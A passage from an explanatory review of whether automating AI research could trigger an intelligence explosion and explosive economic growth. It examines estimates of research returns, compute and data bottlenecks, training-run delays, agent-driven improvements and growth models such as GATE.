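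Laboratories could measure this rate much better than outsiders. They know how much compute each of their models uses, so they could record how much successive models need to reach the same score on the same tasks. Tadepalli has to infer it mainly from the prices of open models. But r is a ratio, so laboratories would also have to report how their spending on staff, experiments and AI agents has grown. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of the laboratories' research budgets goes to running agents.

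METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but this doesn't show whether the acceleration could sustain itself. A test of that has to separate AI's effect on progress from the effect of any growth in staff and compute over the same period.

### How fast an explosion would be

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. Their co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, so a large one-off jump could qualify even with r below 1, while a slow self-sustaining acceleration might not.

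Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. They calculate that AI progress would then become ten times faster within about 18 months if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed it.

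They acknowledge that the evidence is limited, and much of it is not independent of the other work described here. The estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill. They cite Cunningham and colleagues to support their view that current productivity gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it.

Davidson and Houlden's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes everything from progress that slows down to a very fast explosion. The next table shows the results for different values of r, again with λ at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes six months. The last column gives how much software must improve before progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

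| r | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden, central) | 5.8 years | 370 million-fold |
| 1.4 | 3.5 years | 100,000-fold |
| 1.9 (Ho and Whitfill, language models) | 2.2 years | 1,000-fold |
| 3.6 (Davidson and Houlden, high) | 1.5 years | 95-fold |

These times are mostly longer than the 18 months that Chan and colleagues give. The difference depends partly on how much researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Without any duplication (λ = 1) and with an r of 1.9, progress would become ten times faster in 1.6 years.

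The last column matters more for judging whether an explosion would be dramatic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A further thousandfold gain on fixed hardware seems possible, but a gain of several hundred million-fold is much harder to believe. An r of 1.2 could therefore satisfy the condition for an explosion without ever making progress ten times faster.

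The calculation could also understate the speed. Ord points out that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, and it would presumably choose the best mix of adding researchers and making them smarter.

### What would bring it to an end

No one knows how much better software could become on today's chips. Ord lists several limits that progress might reach before the limits of intelligence itself, including how well neural networks can perform with a given amount of compute and how much information the training data contains.

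Some parts of the software have less room for improvement than others. If the code that runs a model's calculations already gets 50% of the maximum performance from its chips, AI can at most double its speed. Slow progress in one part can also limit the gains from improving another. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half the compute. If AI reduces the compute one of them needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. They expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can also improve the part that is holding it back.

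The time needed to go around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time, is another limit. The equations above assume that each improvement immediately helps with the next, but a laboratory may have to train a new model first, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more.

In the earlier example, where r is 1.4, the sixth doubling takes three months. If each doubling required a new three-month training run, the acceleration would stop there. Software efficiency would keep doubling four times a year, a 16-fold annual gain, up from fourfold at the start. Progress could accelerate further only if each run produced more than a doubling or took less time.

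Ord shows that capability can reach infinity on a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a minimum, which he thinks is very likely, capability can still grow faster than any exponential but stays finite on every date. Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software around it, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the underlying model also changes.

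Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Growth would speed up as AI replaced slow human steps, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop could not get any shorter, and level off as software approached a ceiling. During the first phase, r could look well above 1, but a forecaster who extrapolated from it would miss the later phases. Ord argues that returns measured over a limited period cannot show whether growth will explode, and he suggests that governments consider requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

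## Checking for shortages of compute and data

The condition r > 1 assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers also need chips to test new ways of building AI. If a laboratory adds a million AI researchers without adding chips, each has less compute for experiments, so progress may speed up by much less than you would expect from the headcount.

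The earlier formula for complements and substitutes applies here, with K as the compute available for experiments and L as research labour, human or AI. If both start at 1, compute stays fixed and ρ is below zero, even unlimited labour can raise research effort to at most 32 times its starting level at ρ = −0.2, or four times at ρ = −0.5. Davidson uses −0.2 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and gets a maximum speed-up of about 30x. That limit would rule out endless acceleration but still allow a month's progress in a day.

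*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for a software intelligence explosion from the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

| Experimental compute and labour | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r > 1 |
| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | r × labour's exponent > 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | Ideas get easier to find as software improves (β below 0) |

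Whitfill and Wu consider the last requirement implausible because it would mean a human research team of constant size could set off an explosion without AI.

In the middle case, an explosion also requires a high r. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. In a competitive market, compute's exponent equals that share, which leaves an exponent of about a third for labour. r must then exceed 3 for an explosion, but their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9.

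### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that can easily replace labour with compute should use far more compute per researcher. If the relative price of compute falls by 1% and compute per researcher rises by 2%, σ is 2. They had 27 observations, one per company per year, from 2014 to 2024.

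This method gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. But larger models may need larger experiments, so a second version uses as its input the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending from staff to compute, and σ came out at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and labour are perfect complements.

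| Sample or method | σ, compute as the input | σ, near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 would make compute and labour weak complements even in the first version.

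Both versions have serious problems. If the first were right, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed its result. The second relies on a ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. They set research compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant for a decade. If experiments and labour were also perfect complements, the many researchers these companies hired in that time would have added almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

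A constant error in the assumed ratio would not matter, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that the ratio changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About 10% of that went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, total spending on research and development compute was on course to reach $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run shrank.

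The 90% share shows that OpenAI finds experiments valuable. It does not show whether better researchers could manage with fewer of them.

### Whether better thinking can replace experiments

Researchers could make up for a shortage of compute by choosing their experiments better. How much this helps depends on how predictable the results are. Tom Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025) contrasts two possibilities. If the value of every idea is an independent random draw, thinking can't show which one to test, so AI doesn't help. If good ideas follow a pattern, AI could find it and skip many of the failures.

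Researchers could also run smaller experiments. If a laboratory could learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of its frontier model, it could run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. But a one-off gain like this would only raise the limit that compute sets on progress. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small runs already works, and they think more research could improve it.

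There is some historical evidence that labour can replace compute. A reader of Davidson's post commented that the ratio of labour to compute has varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this fairly convincing evidence that ρ is above −0.2, but weaker evidence if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because then the ratio of labour to raw compute is the wrong one to look at.

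Laboratories are also still buying chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. As long as total compute grows faster than the compute each experiment needs, a bottleneck slows research but doesn't stop it.

Ho and Whitfill also propose a trial with randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version of their own trial that varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. If teams with ten times as much AI labour and the same chips made hardly any more progress, compute would be the constraint. Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Only a few organisations could complete that test, because the final step takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

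### Algorithms that need large training runs

A shortage of compute could also limit how much a good algorithm helps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed performance. Together, the improvements they tested raised efficiency only 7.9-fold over an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Adding published estimates for other improvements raised the total to about 76-fold.

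Much of the remaining gain appears only at larger scales. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9x to 29x with a harder performance target. By extrapolation, even an early Transformer would have a 352x advantage at 2023 training budgets. Rebalancing model size and data, following the Chinchilla work, added another 3.7x. These two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. The largest Transformer in their scaling tests had 29 million parameters, so the exact figures depend on a long extrapolation.

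The Transformer's advantage kept growing after its invention because training runs got larger. Standard estimates, including those behind r, count this growth as algorithmic progress, but it would stop if training compute stopped increasing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability is C = A·T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. They replace it with

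C = min(A, T)·T

so that better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them.

| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | C = A·T, with T = 100 | C = min(A, T)·T, with T = 100 | C = min(A, T)·T, with T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

With compute fixed at 100, capability stalls at 10,000, the square of compute, however good the algorithms become. Doubling compute at that point quadruples capability, because better algorithms are already available.

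Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because compute was growing and they had little reason to look for ones that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for those instead, as some university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how much they would find. The small gains at low compute are only weak evidence against the idea, because Gundlach and colleagues mainly tested improvements standard in modern language models.

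Laboratories could settle whether progress depends on growing compute by measuring efficiency at several fixed training budgets every year. Progress does depend on it if efficiency stalls at every fixed budget while still appearing to rise at the frontier.

### Data

Forecasters count some improvements in data as improvements in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". This includes better filtering of pretraining text and the post-training data on which laboratories spend large sums. If Millidge is right, adding AI researchers would speed up progress only to the extent that they could produce better data.

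For pretraining up to 2023, the evidence does not support the claim that most of the efficiency gain came from better data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets that claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its own new dataset but found most earlier web datasets within a factor of three of one another. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of three is about 11% of the 22,000-fold gain, and a factor of ten is about 23%. These figures exclude post-training, where data may matter much more.

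The supply of human data is also a problem. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, models can avoid this shortage by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. The same method suits much of AI research, because an agent can change some code and quickly see whether it runs better. Biology often requires slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

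Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering to be a one-time gain, but they think AI could help build the environments used to train later models. A shortage of data would therefore slow AI research less than it would slow progress in fields where results are hard to check.

Ho and Whitfill want experiments on how much software progress comes from data, because existing studies analyse published models and cannot control which algorithms or data those models used. A laboratory could train an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data. If the new data produced most of the improvement, and AI could not produce more data of the same quality, data would be the bottleneck for software progress.

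### The time needed to train a new model

Ho and Whitfill point out that, given enough AI researchers, the standard research equation predicts unlimited progress almost immediately. It leaves out that experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come before others, no matter how many researchers there are. The most important of these delays is a training run of three months or more.

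Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms also shorten training runs and experiments. But if efficiency doubles, a laboratory can either train an equally good model in half the time or train a better one in the same time, but not both.

Shortening training runs while also improving the model requires larger efficiency gains. Suppose each generation of algorithms is four times as efficient as the last. The laboratory can then halve the length of each run and use the remaining factor of two to improve the model. If runs take 3 months, 1.5 months, about three weeks and so on, any number of generations fit into six months. But the first fourfold gain has to arrive within three months, and it would take 7 to 15 months if efficiency grows between 3x and 10x a year. Shorter runs could therefore sustain an explosion only after research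 had already become much faster.

Laboratories can also keep improving the same model through post-training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Retraining would be the bottleneck if researchers found better algorithms at an increasing rate while the time between major models stopped shrinking and post-training produced smaller and smaller gains.

### Running out of easy improvements

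AI agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. Let h be the share of improvements within the agent's reach, x and y the amounts spent on people and agents, and p and a the rates at which they find improvements. Then

share left to find = h·e^(−p·x − a·y) + (1 − h)·e^(−p·x)

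In this example, agents can reach half of the improvements and find those ten times as fast as people do for the same money (h = 0.5, p = 1, a = 10).

| Amount spent | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 50% |

A laboratory should therefore spend on agents first and switch to people once the agents' returns fall, which happens here after it has spent 0.22 on them. After that, people close the same percentage of the remaining gap per dollar as before. A new model produces a jump in progress but doesn't speed up progress permanently, and running an agent twice doesn't do the work of two people.

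Some evidence from early 2026 fits this pattern. In March, Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. These included adjusting the optimiser's constants and even changing the random seed. By comparison, Muon, an optimiser that people developed for the NanoGPT speedrun, cut training time by 21% and is now widely used. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to such problems. In another, they put it at about a month, so their estimate is very rough.

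The limit may not last, because each new generation of agents can make improvements that the previous one could not. In the model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each doubling of an agent's time horizon lets it increase the next generation's time horizon by more than one doubling. That depends on how many improvements are just slightly too hard for current agents. The model also leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers, and it assumes that thinking alone produces progress and that there is no shortage of compute.

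METR found that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but agents could still be running out of easy improvements. Laboratories release models so often that a separate jump from each new model could look like steady acceleration. A better test would be to keep using one model for several months. If its contribution faded quickly, and each later model produced a smaller jump than the one before, the easy improvements would be running out.

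### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could also speed up without other work speeding up as much. Cunningham and colleagues call the capabilities that help AI improve algorithms "narrow" and those that raise economic output "broad". If algorithmic progress became four times as fast but each gain in efficiency added only a quarter as much to broad capabilities, broad capabilities would improve no faster than they do now.

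This could happen if other kinds of work lacked the data needed for training. Agents might also be good at raising benchmark scores but poor at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The same model could therefore transform software research while doing much less for drug development.

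Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a newsletter article, argues that AI has been improving across many tasks instead of becoming superhuman at a few. Narrow progress could also help AI learn many other jobs, because an agent trying to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that lets it learn from few examples and update its weights during use.

If progress were narrow, scores on coding and optimisation would improve faster than results on work that is hard to check. In METR's November update, the models failed to design useful evaluations, which may be an early sign of this. If the gap widened as AI research accelerated, AGI could arrive many years after the automation of AI research.

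## Working out when automation would make the economy grow explosively

If AI spreads from AI research to most other work, a growth model can estimate how much faster output would grow. But the model first has to account for why growth has been so steady without AI. Output per person in the leading economies has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, as Davidson points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021).

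### Why growth is steady today

Economists call capital accumulable, unlike labour, because a country can save part of its output and turn it into machines but not into people. When the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less output than the last. If the exponent on capital is one third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%.

Today's economy produces roughly 0.33 units of output a year for each unit of capital. If it saves 25% of output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year. Saving alone can't sustain that growth, because doubling capital without adding workers or technology would cut output per unit of capital to 0.21, and capital would then grow by only 0.2% a year.

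Better technology can keep incomes growing, but research depends on people too. Because ideas get harder to find, steady progress has required a growing number of researchers. Davidson thinks it is about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady rise in incomes. The United Nations projects that population growth will slow this century, so on this account incomes should also grow more slowly unless something other than people can do research. Most rival theories produce constant growth only if some parameter takes one exact value, and they give no good reason why it should.

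### When output can buy workers

AI that can replace workers makes labour accumulable, because a company can buy more of it. In the simplest case, capital includes AI workers and output is proportional to capital, so extra capital no longer runs short of people to use it. Then

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

| Output per unit of capital | Growth with 25% saving and 5% depreciation |
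|---|---|
| 0.33 (roughly today's) | 3.3% |
| 0.6 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 20% |
| 1.4 | 30% |

Explosive growth requires capital to be about four times as productive as it is now. Saving more isn't enough, because at today's ratio of output to capital the economy would have to save 106% of its output. Full automation removes the diminishing returns to capital but doesn't guarantee explosive growth. Growth stays at 3.3% if the machines that replace people are expensive for what they produce.

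Growth settles at a constant rate if output per unit of capital stays fixed, but Trammell and Korinek show that the growth rate keeps rising if technology keeps raising output per unit of capital. For example, the number of robots might double one year and triple the next. Under standard assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to prevent this acceleration, even if higher returns led people to save less.

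### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be. In their model, labour has an exponent of 0.7 and other capital 0.3, technology stands still, and the economy divides its investment between AI workers and equipment. Growth exceeds 30% if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

Hardware and electricity to do the work of one average American would cost about $15,000, assuming that AI software matches the efficiency of the brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a dollar of hardware performs 2×10¹⁸ operations a year. That is low enough for explosive growth if the economy saves at least 20% of its output. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and East Asian countries considerably more.

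The next table applies their model to other costs, again with 25% saving and 5% depreciation.

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 2.5% |
| $50,000 | 11% |
| $15,000 | 32% |
| $5,000 | 76% |

The cost of an AI worker depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's speed. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, an AI worker would cost $1.5 million. Even with chips improving 1.49x a year, that cost would take more than 11 years to fall to $15,000. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson added improving computers to a simple growth model. In the model, output grew 4.3% a year before machine intelligence became widespread and about 40% a year afterwards, close to the rate at which he assumed computers improved.

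Erdil and Besiroglu assume that depreciation is far below 30% a year, which favours fast growth. This is reasonable for buildings but less so for chips. If chips last five years and lose a fifth of their value each year, growth at $15,000 per worker drops from 32% to about 23%.

The other is that AI workers can work with very little equipment. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers, which leaves about $6,400 of equipment for each one. The average American worker uses $424,000 of capital, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. An AI accountant might need almost none of that, but an AI builder needs machinery and materials. If AI workers needed as much equipment as people, each job would still require the same $424,000 of capital, and a $15,000 AI worker would add less than 4% to it. Output per unit of capital would then hardly change, and neither would growth.

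### Adding ideas

The analysis so far has held technology fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what happens when part of output pays for research. Let a be the exponent on everything that output can buy. As before, λ/β measures how much technology improves for a given increase in research effort.

Suppose output rises by 1%. The economy can then afford 1% more capital, which raises output by a%, and 1% more research, which eventually raises it by λ/β%. If those gains add up to more than the original 1%, each round is larger than the last, so growth accelerates when

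a + λ/β > 1

For the US economy as a whole, λ/β is about 0.32, so the threshold for a is 0.68. If output can buy only machines, a is about a third. Adding λ/β gives a total of 0.65, which is below 1, so growth would die out without a rising population. If output can also buy workers, only land and other natural resources remain fixed. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share of income below 5%, which makes a about 0.95 and raises the total to 1.27, above 1.

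If technology improved at a fixed rate regardless of output, growth would instead settle at a higher rate. Under Trammell and Korinek's formula, that rate would be 20 times the rate of technical progress if land's share of income were 5%, so progress of 1.5% a year would eventually give 30% annual growth.

A total above 1 doesn't determine how soon growth becomes explosive. With a total of 1.27, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.27, so it rises slowly at first. Ignoring depreciation, the time until growth becomes explosive depends on how fast the economy grows just after automation.

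| Growth just after automation | Years until growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| 3% | 111 |
| 10% | 25 |
| 20% | 6 |

Ideas therefore determine whether growth accelerates, but whether this happens within a few years or a century depends largely on the cost of AI workers. A forecaster who has established that returns are increasing still needs to estimate that cost to predict when growth would accelerate.

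### The argument from history

Davidson argues that accelerating growth would be a return to an older pattern. When food was scarce, labour was accumulable because higher output supported more people, whose ideas raised output again. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when birth rates in developed countries began to fall as incomes rose.

In the estimates Davidson uses, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. David Roodman fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, and the curve goes to infinity in 2047. His model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

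Those dates are not useful as forecasts because the trend has already broken. Growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then about 500 years to reach 3%. If the next tenfold rise had sped up by the same proportion, it would have taken 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. Growth since 1960 has also been slower than Roodman's model implies. Davidson attributes this slowdown to the end of the population loop, which AI workers could restore.

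It is uncertain whether that loop caused the earlier acceleration. Nobody measured output in the ancient world, so estimates of it are very rough. World growth does seem to have risen throughout the period from 1500 to 1900, but this could have been one slow transition rather than part of a longer acceleration. Most research on very long-run growth emphasises a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's own results give this view some support, because growth in that period was faster than his model predicts.

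In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer found better evidence for the population loop. He compared five regions that had developed in isolation and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120. But geography could explain part of the match, since Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia did.

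If a single transition caused the acceleration, history gives less reason to expect that more workers would bring ever faster growth, though history would still show that the growth rate can rise tenfold and stay there. The condition on a and λ/β, which relies on modern data, provides a stronger case for acceleration.

### If AI automates only part of the work

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled automation task by task in 2017. In their model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Faster growth lasts only if automation keeps taking a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, or eventually takes all of them. They also show that AI research could produce a singularity under some conditions, but essential tasks that improve slowly can hold growth down even when nearly all tasks are automated.

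Amdahl's law gives a rough version of the result. If automated tasks cost nothing and workers move to the remaining tasks, automating half of all work doubles output once. Automating half of the remaining work every decade doubles output every decade, which is 7% growth a year. For 30% annual growth, the share of work left to people has to shrink by 23% every year.

A burst of automation could therefore make growth explosive for a while, even without increasing returns. Automating 90% of work would multiply output by ten, and if that took a little under nine years, growth would average 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu count this as one of three ways AI could cause explosive growth, along with a fast-growing AI workforce and the feedback from ideas. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

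### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects the growth model to the compute trends used in AI forecasts. It is structured like the models that link the economy to the climate. The first of its three parts converts investment in chips and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of AI workers available to do them. The third calculates output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

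With its default settings, GATE predicted that the world economy would grow 23% in 2027, which the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found astonishing. The forecast depends on enormous investment. Epoch AI reported that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about a fifth of world output. The potential reward is also enormous, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and full automation could capture much of that.

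Companies are investing only about $1 trillion in AI in 2026, so GATE's forecast for 2027 assumes a build-up that never happened. The model assumes that a single planner chooses investment to maximise everyone's consumption and, by default, knows in advance how much compute automation requires. Real investors don't know this, and they can't collect all the benefits of their research. Users can switch on modules that address both problems. Epoch AI says that GATE's predictions are not its own forecasts, and the model is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting dates. Users can vary the effective compute gap, change how easily automated tasks substitute for the rest, or limit how fast chip supply can grow.

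GATE leaves out AI's effect on technology in the rest of the economy. Including it would often have produced hyperbolic growth and infinite future consumption, which the planner's calculation can't handle. Epoch AI notes that models of this kind, in which growth comes only from accumulating inputs, often predict that growth levels off after full automation. We therefore can't use GATE to judge whether growth would keep accelerating. Leaving out AI's effect on technology makes GATE's growth estimates too low, while ignoring possible shortages of training data may make its predicted date for automation too early.

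### Feedback through chips and robots

AI can improve the supply of chips as well as software. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note for Forethought, distinguishes two ways this could happen. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also build the factories and make the chips.

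| Loop | Returns to research (r) | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The estimate of r for chip technology starts from historical data, which give a value of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research. The adjustments to that value are judgements. Human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs, which reduces r to 3. Better chips also let developers train more capable models, which might double r to 6, but the depletion of easy improvements brings it back to about 4. Some experts think current chip technology is close to its physical limits, which would lower r further.

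For chip production, r exceeds 1 under weaker assumptions. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is about 1 even if the robots' design doesn't improve. Any improvement raises r above 1, unless the difficulty of extracting raw materials grows faster than technology can compensate.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a 75% probability that at least one of the software and chip-technology loops would sustain acceleration, and a 90% probability that at least one of all three loops would. These estimates are lower than the 82.5% and 96.5% that would follow if the loops were independent, because some problems would weaken several loops at once. For example, extra intelligence might add little to research in any field.

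All five probabilities assume that AI has already automated the work in question and that people don't slow the process down through regulation or other choices. A feedback loop that depends on building data centres could strengthen with every round and still take many years to transform the economy, because data centres are slow to build.

### Linking research across the economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these loops with the ordinary economy. They describe research as a network with a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In a second, economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research.

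Their condition for explosive growth is that the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns to ideas, even if neither is strong enough to do so alone.

In a simplified example, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work elsewhere, and each task keeps a constant share of its sector's costs. The amount of AI labour depends on the efficiency of software, the performance of chips per dollar and the money spent on chips. If a 1% increase in AI labour raises these three by percentages that add up to more than 1%, growth accelerates.

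| Source of additional AI labour | Response if AI did all the work | Share of work AI does | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 0.9% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Better chips | 4% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Higher output, which buys more chips | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Total | | | 1.15% |

The 0.9 is an assumption, chosen because software progress on its own would slow down at that level. The 4 is Forethought's estimate of r for chip technology. Together, the loops are strong enough for an explosion. If the software response were only 0.7%, the total would be 0.95%, just short of the threshold. Raising the share of other work that AI does from 5% to a little over 6% would make up the difference.

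So the software-only test can give the wrong answer about the whole economy. Even if r is below 1 for software, a small amount of automation elsewhere can make growth explosive, mainly because returns in chip research appear so high. If those returns are closer to 1 than 4, then with a software response of 0.7%, AI would have to do 15% of the other work for growth to become explosive.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, with 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. That condition matters because automation that stays at 5% in other sectors will add less and less to output if the remaining 95% of the work is hard to replace.

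By contrast, Trammell and Korinek's review finds that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone may not be, because research may depend on steps that more researchers can't speed up. The two results are compatible if the small amount of automation outside software completes the feedback loop. But a forecaster who doubts that AI can do even 5% of chip research and production should not rely on the six-year figure.

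The simulation also assumes full automation of software research instead of predicting when it will happen, so a forecaster has to add the six years to a separate date. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, which would put the singularity by late 2033. Kwa's date for 99% automation is late 2032, which would put it by late 2038. Both estimates err on the early side, because neither milestone requires the full automation that the simulation assumes.

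Output statistics might give little warning of explosive growth. On the simplest hyperbolic path, an economy that starts at 3% growth and reaches a singularity six years later is growing at 6% after three years and 12% after four and a half. It reaches 30% only about seven months before the singularity, when output is 50% higher than at the start. An economy whose growth rate stopped rising at 12% would never meet the definition of explosive growth. Chip performance, software efficiency and the share of chip research done by AI should all change earlier than output, so they are better for testing the model early.

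## Testing the growth forecast against tasks that stay slow

An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes this comparison from Charles Jones, the economist behind the research equation. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) explains the steady growth with "weak links". These are tasks that are all necessary, so the slowest ones limit output however fast the others improve. If people still have to do enough of these tasks, even extremely capable AI could raise growth only modestly.

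### Two tasks, one of them free

Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks with outputs a and b, and total output is their harmonic mean:

Y = 2/(1/a + 1/b)

This is the earlier formula for complements with ρ = −1, or an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one half. If a and b both start at 1 and AI makes the first task free, output rises to 2 but no higher.

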